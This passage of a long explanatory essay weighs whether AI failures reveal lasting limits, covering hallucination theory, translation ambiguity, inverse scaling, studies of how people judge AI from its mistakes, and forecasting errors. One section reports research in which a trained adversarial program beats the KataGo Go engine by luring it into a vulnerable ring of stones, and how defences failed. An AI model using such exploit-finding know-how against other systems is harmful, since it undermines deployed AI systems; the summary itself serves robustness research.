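The proofs have little bearing on the failures that people usually display. Circuits of the relevant kind can count, so the limit does not explain why ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "strawberry". It also does not explain why models in the Apple study failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, because those models could write out their steps. The results in favour of transformers show that suitable parameters exist, but as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions, they do not show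 that training will find them. Anyone who claims that transformers can never reason in many steps has to explain what stops training from finding those parameters.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an online post from 2024, shows how hard it was to judge from failures alone whether a limit would last. Language models were bad at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, and did much worse when researchers disguised the problem with meaningless words. The post called this the strongest evidence that larger models would not solve the problem, though it also acknowledged the proofs about written steps. Within a few months it included a note that o1-preview, which reasons in steps, did much better on both versions.

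### "The box was in the pen"

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and the first full-time researcher on machine translation, published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and the story ends with John very happy.

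English speakers understand that "pen" means a playpen because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen. The grammar and the dictionary don't settle the meaning. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work it out.

Bar-Hillel's example was more than a showcase failure because he explained why the programs failed. Good translation needs knowledge of the world, and the translation programs of the time had only dictionaries and grammar. He also considered the obvious fix of giving the machine an encyclopedia, but dismissed it as "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts, many of which they work out only when they need them.

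The diagnosis was good. Ambiguous words remained a serious problem for machine translation for decades, first in programs that used hand-written rules and later in ones that used statistics about short phrases. Better dictionaries did not solve the problem over that time.

The "never" was much weaker, because it depended on the assumption that people would have to put the knowledge into the machine fact by fact. Language models pick up a great deal about boxes, toys and playpens by learning to predict text. Given the whole story, current chatbots generally choose a word for a playpen, such as "parc" in French or "Laufstall" in German. This alone is weak evidence, since Bar-Hillel's sentence has appeared in many textbooks and articles. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence from many sentences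 with ambiguous words. Language models that had seen worked examples or received extra training matched or beat leading translation systems, including DeepL, in four of five language directions, but none of the systems chose correctly every time.

Minsky and Papert's theorem holds for every possible choice of weights in a precisely defined machine. Bar-Hillel's argument, however, applies only to the programs he could imagine, and he didn't imagine one that would learn most of what it needed from ordinary text.

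### Invented facts

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models have invented facts since the earliest chatbots, even though developers have tried hard to prevent this.

The explanation that Kalai and colleagues offer has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. A model that generates statements can also be used to judge them, by treating a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model is bad at judging, it must also be bad at generating. In mathematical form:

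generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The judging error rate is measured on an even mix of true and false statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is also small for a birthday, because there are 364 wrong dates. If the model has no information about the birthday, it judges dates no better than chance, so its judging error rate is one half. Doubling that gives one, and the other two terms are small, so nearly all the dates it generates will be wrong.

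The researchers then estimate how often a model will be in this position. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one to get it right. They adapt a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birds that someone records in a wood belong to species they saw only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this argument.

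The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which total about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person. The guaranteed minimum error rate is therefore about 18% minus δ, rather than 20%. The bound holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

The result does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so it covers more methods than the proofs about circuits do. But a model can avoid this limit too, by saying "I don't know", though its output then departs from the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns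 them into assistants.

The second part of the explanation is that later training has not solved the problem because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers checked worked this way. The researchers suggest telling the model, for example, to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with a penalty of 9 points for a mistake. A model that is 80% confident would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it would do better to say "I don't know".

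OpenAI illustrated the difference in an article about the paper. On a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini almost always answered, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model looks slightly worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

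More recent measurements suggest that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, the fact that a physicist did not formulate special relativity rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. When the models had to choose between the two names without searching the web, their error rates on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of the cases they got wrong, the models answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

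Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, that outweigh the details of the question. The invented birthdays have a different cause, and a model that had memorized every fact could still make these errors. They found similar errors in 500 questions about everyday choices, modelled on cases like the car wash. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. All four are large language models, so a tenfold difference suggests that much of the problem comes from how developers build and train particular models rather than from a limit of the method.

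Whether a failure lasts depends partly on its cause, as a letter-counting example that Kalai and colleagues also discuss shows. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three D's, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning helps with counting because the answer can be worked out from the word itself, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday and has to look it up or admit that it doesn't know.

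### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Some failures have lasted even though no one has proved that they must. One of the best examples comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computer programs have played Go better than the best humans since about 2017.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same trick worked against other Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to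 win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

The researchers found this failure through a long search, but they reported how often the attack worked, and anyone could repeat it. The failure shows that a program can be far better than any human on average and still have a serious weakness that an opponent can exploit almost every time.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. For each one they trained a new attacking program against the defended version:

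| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly training an attacker and a defender against each other | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the old attacks, so retesting them against only those attacks would have suggested that the problem was solved. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

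The third defence also tested whether the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, which combines information from neighbouring points and so might have trouble following a group of stones all the way around a ring. If this were the whole cause, a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, should have been much safer. It wasn't, so the weakness is not limited to one type of network. It may come from the way these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, since those games rarely produce such rings, but this is still a hypothesis.

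This weakness has survived several serious attempts at repair, which is good evidence that it is hard to remove. It persisted even though Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games. This does not show that the weakness is permanent, since three defences are a small part of what researchers could try. How much a rare weakness matters depends on the use, because an attacker who can try repeatedly will find it, while ordinary opponents almost never will. Rare situations can also matter without an attacker, and are one reason self-driving cars took longer than their developers had promised.

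### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A failure that gets worse as models grow might seem to be the best evidence of a lasting limit. In 2022 a group of researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, that offered up to $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The judges tested the entries on several families of models of different sizes. They gave 11 entries a third prize and awarded no first or second prizes.

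In one winning task, models had to write a quotation with an unusual last word. If the quotation began "Absence makes the heart grow" and had to end in "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Another task gave a familiar mathematical symbol a new value, and larger models more often used the usual one. In a third, models read descriptions of bets and had to say whether the person had made the right decision, given what they knew at the time. Larger models more often judged the decision by whether the person had won.

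*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) proposed four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. They may repeat memorized text instead of following instructions, imitate bad patterns in their training data, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or learn the wrong lesson from correct but misleading examples in the prompt. These causes are plausible, and the first explains "fonder" well, but none implies that a still larger model must do worse.

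*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested the 11 tasks on larger models, the largest trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still declined steadily on only four tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then rose. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on the questions about the bets as they grew, but the company reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered all of them correctly.

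The idea of an easier task helps explain such reversals. Suppose a question contains the word "not". A small model may understand so little that it guesses and is right half the time. A medium-sized model understands the rest of the question but misses the "not", so it answers the easier question without that word and is nearly always wrong. A large model takes the "not" into account and is nearly always right. Better understanding caused the decline from the small model to the medium one, and someone who extended that trend would have wrongly predicted that the large model would do even worse.

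Even a carefully measured downward trend is limited evidence of a lasting limit unless something explains why it should continue. The contest is still better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because the organizers tested many models on whole sets of questions. Performance on four tasks kept declining, so scaling did not fix every failure in the range that Wei and colleagues tested.

### Four questions to ask about a claimed limit

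Someone who meets a claim that a failure marks a lasting limit can ask four questions:

1. **Is the cause known?** A proof is the strongest answer, followed by an explanation that correctly predicts new failures. A plausible story that someone made up after seeing the failure is much weaker. It helps to ask what the explanation rules out, as the researchers did when they gave KataGo a different network.
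2. **Does the cause belong to the model or to the method?** If another system built in the same way succeeds, the method allows success. Some limits are also wider than AI. No computer can quickly solve a problem that is hard for every possible program, so failing at one does not show a special weakness of language models.
3. **Can a change of method avoid it?** The way to find out is to list what the explanation assumes. Perceptrons had one layer, the circuit results assume that a transformer answers immediately, and Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to supply the facts.
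4. **Has it survived serious attempts at repair?** A failure that nobody has tried to fix may disappear as soon as someone does. If capable people with a strong reason to fix it have tried several approaches, its survival means much more. The test has to use new examples or new attacks, since a repair may cover only the old ones.

The same questions can be applied to the seven-legged spider from the previous section. Vatsa and colleagues argue that the method itself causes such failures, but they don't prove it, and the models' occasional successes with missing parts count against the strongest form of their argument. Developers could add better descriptions to the training data, or use a second model to count the legs and prompt corrections. The failure has outlasted several generations of image models, but there is little public evidence of how hard anyone has tried to fix it. Given these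 answers, it is reasonable to expect more spiders with the wrong number of legs next year, but not to conclude that AI will never get the number right.

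## How people generalise from a machine's mistakes

People who see an AI program's drawing of a seven-legged spider often judge the program as they would judge a person who drew it. Few ask whether anyone knows the cause of the error or has tried to fix it. Economists and psychologists have studied this habit in experiments, but they have nearly always asked participants about existing systems rather than about what AI will be able to do later.

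### Why an easy mistake counts against a person

When a person gets an easy question wrong, we learn more about them than when they get a hard one wrong. Imagine two mathematics students, one strong and one weak, with the following chances on a single question:

| Result | Strong student | Weak student | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 1% | 30% | Weak student, by 30 to 1 |
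| Fails a hard question | 40% | 90% | Weak student, by 2.25 to 1 |
| Passes an easy question | 99% | 70% | Strong student, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Passes a hard question | 60% | 10% | Strong student, by 6 to 1 |

Failing an easy question is strong evidence that a student is weak, because strong students almost never do it. Examiners score standardized tests with statistical models that work the same way.

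This reasoning works only if the questions people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for whoever is answering. Suppose a good program answers 90% of questions correctly and a poor one 60%, and neither does better on the questions that people find easy. Any failure is then 4 to 1 evidence that the program is the poor one, and any success is 1.5 to 1 evidence that it is the good one. Someone who used the students' figures would react far too strongly to a failure on an easy question or a success on a hard one.

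Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. Projection can be partial, so they write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI system as:

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is a number from 0, for no projection, to 1, for complete projection.

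Dreyfuss and Raux do not insist that projection is irrational. Most users know little about how a program works or what its training data contained, and comparing it with a person at least lets them learn something from a few examples. How far the comparison misleads them depends on how much the tasks that are hard for the program differ from those that are hard for people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar habit in how people predict choices. People expected an AI system to make the same choices they would, about as strongly as they expected this of other people, but they predicted other people's choices more accurately.

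### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict whether a machine would succeed. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

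They then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another group of 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was close to its actual success rate. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

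As questions got harder, participants' estimates of performance fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. This may be because people expect computers to be good at mathematics, rather than because they project human ideas of difficulty onto them less. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about human test-takers, estimates for humans fell almost as gently as those for ChatGPT.

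The next part of the experiment resembled seeing a screenshot of a failure. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As projection predicts, they lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised it more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

Difficulty had a smaller effect for failures than for successes. By the study's estimates, an easy failure lowered confidence by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, while a hard success raised it by about 13 points more than an easy one. The hard and easy problems were somewhat further apart in the success condition, but not by enough to explain the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalize between problems that seem alike. Since participants were predicting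 a hard problem, an easy failure may have seemed less relevant.

All of these predictions were about one version of ChatGPT, which much stronger models have since replaced. The experiment therefore shows how people reason about an existing system. It found no link between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for the machine, but this may not hold for other systems or subjects.

### Two kinds of useless answer

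Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. Its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

A person might misunderstand a question in some of these ways. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back is useless but on the same subject. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers chose five pairs of wrong answers from real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

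In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three good answers from Dewey followed by two bad ones. Half saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the stranger ones. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. The bad answers lowered this estimate 80% more in the group that saw the stranger mistakes, and lowered trust 75% more.

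At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among participants who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. That is only about 6 people against 15, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

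Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which usually gives useful answers. The strange mistakes may even do less harm in practice, since a parent who asks about car seats will immediately notice that an answer is about baby food. Like the mathematics experiment, this one measured opinions of a current system. It did not examine whether a later version of Dewey would make the same mistakes.

### Successes that persuade too much

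Projection can also make people trust AI too much. Someone who sees a program solve a problem that defeats most adults may assume that it can do everything those adults find easy. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason people use language models when they shouldn't: people who have seen a model write poems don't expect it to get simple arithmetic wrong.

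Dreyfuss and Raux tested what happens when people can learn from experience. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw after each decision whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

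Projection makes people less likely to choose the mixed plan. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more capable, and so expects it to win on easy problems too. In the theoretical model that accompanies the experiment, a person who projects completely always ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, however much evidence they see.

The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. For 59 participants it was called Morgan and typed out its answers, and for another 58 it was a "black box". Fewer participants gave both kinds of problem to the black box than to Morgan (15% against 34%), and more chose the best plan (73% against 55%). An earlier, larger round of the experiment found the first difference but not the second. The researchers think the second was missing because many participants in that round had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

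*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers a much wider range of questions, drawn from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. The researchers collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated whether an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and revised the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers used a program to look for pairs that would lead them to change it.

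They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would affect people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer would barely affect it. We would expect this if people reasoned about AI as they do about students.

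A more capable model can do worse when people decide what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. After a short trial, a user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. The first model would then be right every time, while the second, if asked equal numbers of questions in each subject, would be right only two-thirds of the time.

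To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight models on how well people's confidence matched whether the answers were right. For each answer, a model gets b points if the answer is right and α × (1 − b) points if it is wrong, where b is a person's confidence in the answer, from 0 to 1. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. With a larger α, misplaced confidence lowers the score more, which suits a user who relies on a model only when very sure of it.

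With α at 1, for a user who needs to be only 50% confident, GPT-4 scored 0.569, the best of the eight models. With α at 99, for a user who needs to be 99% confident, it scored 0.379, the worst. But the best score at that setting was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a much smaller model, and these scores imply that people's average confidence in wrong answers was a little over 60% for both. The researchers also used BERT to predict people's confidence for this comparison instead of asking them directly. The comparison is therefore better evidence that confidence can fail to track ability than that GPT-4 was especially misleading.

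In one example, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this naturally became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question about another player correctly, but it got that one wrong. Here too, people were judging a current model's abilities, and Vafa and colleagues note that such judgements may change as people learn more about AI.

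### From one system to others

People also generalise from one AI system to another. Earlier research mostly looked at how a mistake affects trust in the system that made it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews work in which people had no preference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person until they saw how each performed. After seeing a mistake, they reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In an experiment by Andrew Prahl and a colleague, participants relied on a human adviser only about 5% less after an error, according to Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans*.

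Longoni and colleagues tested whether one system's failure also damages the reputation of unrelated systems. In 13 studies, mostly about government services, 3,724 participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person. One article, based on a real case, described a disabled woman in Arkansas whose paid care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology and who read about a different case.

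One possible explanation for the gap is that people believe algorithms make more mistakes. In some studies, the researchers therefore told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average, but the gap remained. It was just as large among people who did better on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms as among those who did worse.

The explanation with the most support is that people think algorithms are all much alike. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common and that different contractors had trained them, the average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This is fairly good evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, because the description should not have removed such a dislike. But the description came close to telling participants that one algorithm's failure was weak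 evidence about the next. The gap between the ratings for the algorithm and the person also disappeared when a person would check the second algorithm's work and make the final decision.

In the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues again found that people generalise more broadly from AI errors than from comparable human errors. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. This fits a result that Longoni and colleagues review, in which a mistake reduced reliance on an algorithm no more than on a person if the algorithm could learn.

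Whether people are wrong to generalise in this way depends on the systems. Government agencies buy algorithms from different companies or build their own, so a failure in Arkansas may be weak evidence about an algorithm in Kentucky. Chatbots have more in common, since developers train them by similar methods on much of the same text. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 AI models, which gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when they failed, compared with 33% expected by chance. The best models agreed more often than the weaker ones. Someone who sees one chatbot fail therefore has some reason to expect its current rivals to fail on the same question.

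There is much less reason to expect a system's successors to share its failures, as the record of GPT-3's published failures showed. People who think that AI cannot learn from mistakes might well expect a failure to last, but Longoni and colleagues and Dai and colleagues asked about other systems, not later ones. The closest this research comes to the question of progress is an extension of Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model in which the AI improves over time. In this extension, people who assume that tasks difficult for humans are also difficult for AI adopt it too late and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this prediction.

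### An experiment in which easy mistakes did not matter more

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but their results did not support this. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to arrangements of seven boxes with a fork. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

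Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth, so someone who expects it to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

More mistakes led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 after hard ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Easy mistakes had a slightly larger effect than hard ones on answers to a questionnaire about AI in general, which included statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". The bids measured how much people relied on an existing tool, and the questionnaire also asked about AI as it is now.

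This result conflicts less with the mathematics experiment than it seems to. Dreyfuss and Raux found that an easy failure lowered people's estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, a 5-point drop in the expected chance of success lowers the expected reward by 2.5 cents. The bids are compatible with an effect of that size and also with no effect.

The diagrams may also have been too similar in difficulty. A person can draw seven connected boxes without much trouble, even if it takes longer than drawing three. In the mathematics experiment, nearly everyone could solve the easiest problems and most people failed the hardest, so a mistake on an easy problem stood out more.

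Participants in the diagram study also had a better chance to learn the tool's weaknesses. They saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, with all the mistakes at one end, and then a summary. Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators, which are very unlike humans, because they know what to expect from them. Someone who has seen exactly where a tool fails has less need to guess from what humans find difficult. People in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with 60 decisions had more examples but no such clear pattern, and many still gave every problem to the AI.

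Another possibility is that mistakes change what people say more than what they do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it when they had to do the task. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the parents who saw Dewey's strange mistakes were less likely to choose the link to the chatbot.

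Familiarity with AI may also matter. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their mathematics predictions in December 2023, before the strawberry question had made chatbots' absurd mistakes famous. In the diagram study, Anthis and colleagues found that participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones, while the others showed no such difference. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so another study would need to confirm the result.

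## What imagination and impatience do to judgements of progress

To estimate how long an AI failure will last, people have to consider how developers might fix it. Those who cannot think of a way often conclude that there is none, while those who think of one immediately often expect developers to fix the failure soon. Either conclusion can be badly wrong, because both depend on what the person can imagine.

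### What machines would never do

Turing (1950) argued that a computer might one day answer written questions well enough to pass for a person, and replied to nine objections. In one group, the "Arguments from Various Disabilities", the critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that no machine will ever do some further thing. Suggestions included being kind, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

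The critics usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing thought they were generalising without noticing. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, so they concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

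Like the children's evidence, which is real but all comes from one place, the critics' evidence all came from one period, when machines could store very little. Turing traced many of the limitations to this, and noted that until recently a memory of even a thousand digits had been very rare. His reply is stronger than general advice to keep an open mind, because he identified a cause of the limitations that was already changing. Similarly, the experience of someone who has used only the chatbots of 2024 is a good guide to other chatbots of that year, but it is a good guide to later ones only if the causes of the failures stay the same.

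### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, people have the facts they need but won't accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, people reason well from what they know but lack the most important fact, which nobody has discovered yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know the chemical makeup of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they give off, proved him wrong. Clarke thought nobody could have imagined such an instrument beforehand.

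Both kinds occur in arguments about AI. When Marcus published ChatGPT's mistakes in tables of states and provinces, OpenAI was already selling a model that avoided them, so anyone who took these mistakes for a lasting limit had missed an available fact. Bar-Hillel's argument about machine translation was more like Comte's, because it did not allow for programs that learn from ordinary text.

Clarke's best-known conclusion is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". The examples cannot support this, because Clarke chose only statements that had turned out wrong. Scientists who said that no machine could run forever without a source of energy were right, but books about failed predictions leave them out. Clarke had plenty of imagination and made the opposite mistake of expecting too much. In a talk around 1970, Clarke expected ultra-intelligent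 machines "probably" by 2001, and suggested that specially bred animals, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, could solve the shortage of servants.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name "Philosophers' Syndrome" for mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. He was writing about consciousness, where the opposite mistake is also common. Some philosophers find it easy to picture zombies, which behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing, and conclude that zombies are possible. Dennett replied that they had not pictured them carefully. For example, a zombie would have to be just as likely as we are to develop words for thoughts and feelings. People who overlook such details make zombies "appear less preposterous than they are". A plan for fixing an AI system can likewise seem feasible because it leaves out the difficult part.

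### Today's tools and tomorrow's difficulty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in the 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that AI researchers can also misjudge timing, because they know how hard the work is. Employers pay them to do what is difficult with current tools, so the work always feels difficult, even as the tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it took for anything the whole field could do with neural networks to become something one graduate student could do in a week. The most common answer was five years.

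Yudkowsky also gave historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. People had also said that flight was decades away when it really was, so Yudkowsky did not claim that such remarks always mean success is near. If experts are as likely to make them shortly before a success as long before it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the remarks are no evidence of when the success will come.

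These two examples cannot show how often that happens, because Yudkowsky picked them for being surprising. Sometimes experts see a success coming. By 1962 NASA had settled on the basic plan that put people on the Moon seven years later. In a field like that, having no plan would have been a good sign that success was not close.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. Another said that programs would not get 80% or 90% of Winograd schemas right, when they then got 50% to 60%. Language models passed 90% in 2019, about when the two years ended. The forecast was therefore nearly right for those two years, but the difficulty did not last much longer.

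More recent judgements have lasted less time. In February 2026 Scientific American reported that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". That May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946.

### The argument in steps

The argument from lack of imagination can be set out like this:

1. I cannot see how an AI system could come to do X.
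2. If there were a way, I would be able to see it.
3. So there is no way.
4. So AI will never do X.

The second premise is usually false. Comte could not have foreseen the spectroscope, and most of us know far less about AI than Comte knew about science. A weaker version is more likely to be true. It says that if success were close, people who had looked for a route would probably have found one. It supports only the conclusion that success is probably not close, and how strongly it does so depends on who has looked and how hard.

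Suppose a goal is equally likely to be three or thirty years away. A casual observer would probably see no route to it in either case, say with a probability of 95% if the goal is near and 99% if it is far. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, and the observer's failure to see a route raises the probability of the longer wait from 50% to only 51%. Specialists who have searched for years might have a 40% chance of seeing no route if the goal is near and a 95% chance if it is far. The ratio is then about 2.4, and their failure raises the probability of the longer wait to 70%. These figures are invented, but a ratio like the specialists' is worth taking seriously, though it falls far short of showing that the goal will never be reached.

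An example from mathematics suggests how much we can conclude when experts search for a long time without success. Erdős conjectured that, for n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. According to Physics World, OpenAI said its model beat this limit with "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory", a field that seems to have little to do with the problem. Eighty years without a counterexample had been good evidence that the obvious approaches would fail, but much weaker evidence against approaches from elsewhere in mathematics.

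Even the claim that nobody knows how to solve a problem can be false. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems changed the status of 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, but the people keeping the list had not heard of the solutions.

Despite AI's successes, experts' failure to solve a problem was still a good sign that AI would find it hard too. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Even the best system failed on nearly all the unsolved problems that Bloom chose in advance for Epoch AI.

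### Judging a technology by what it delivers at once

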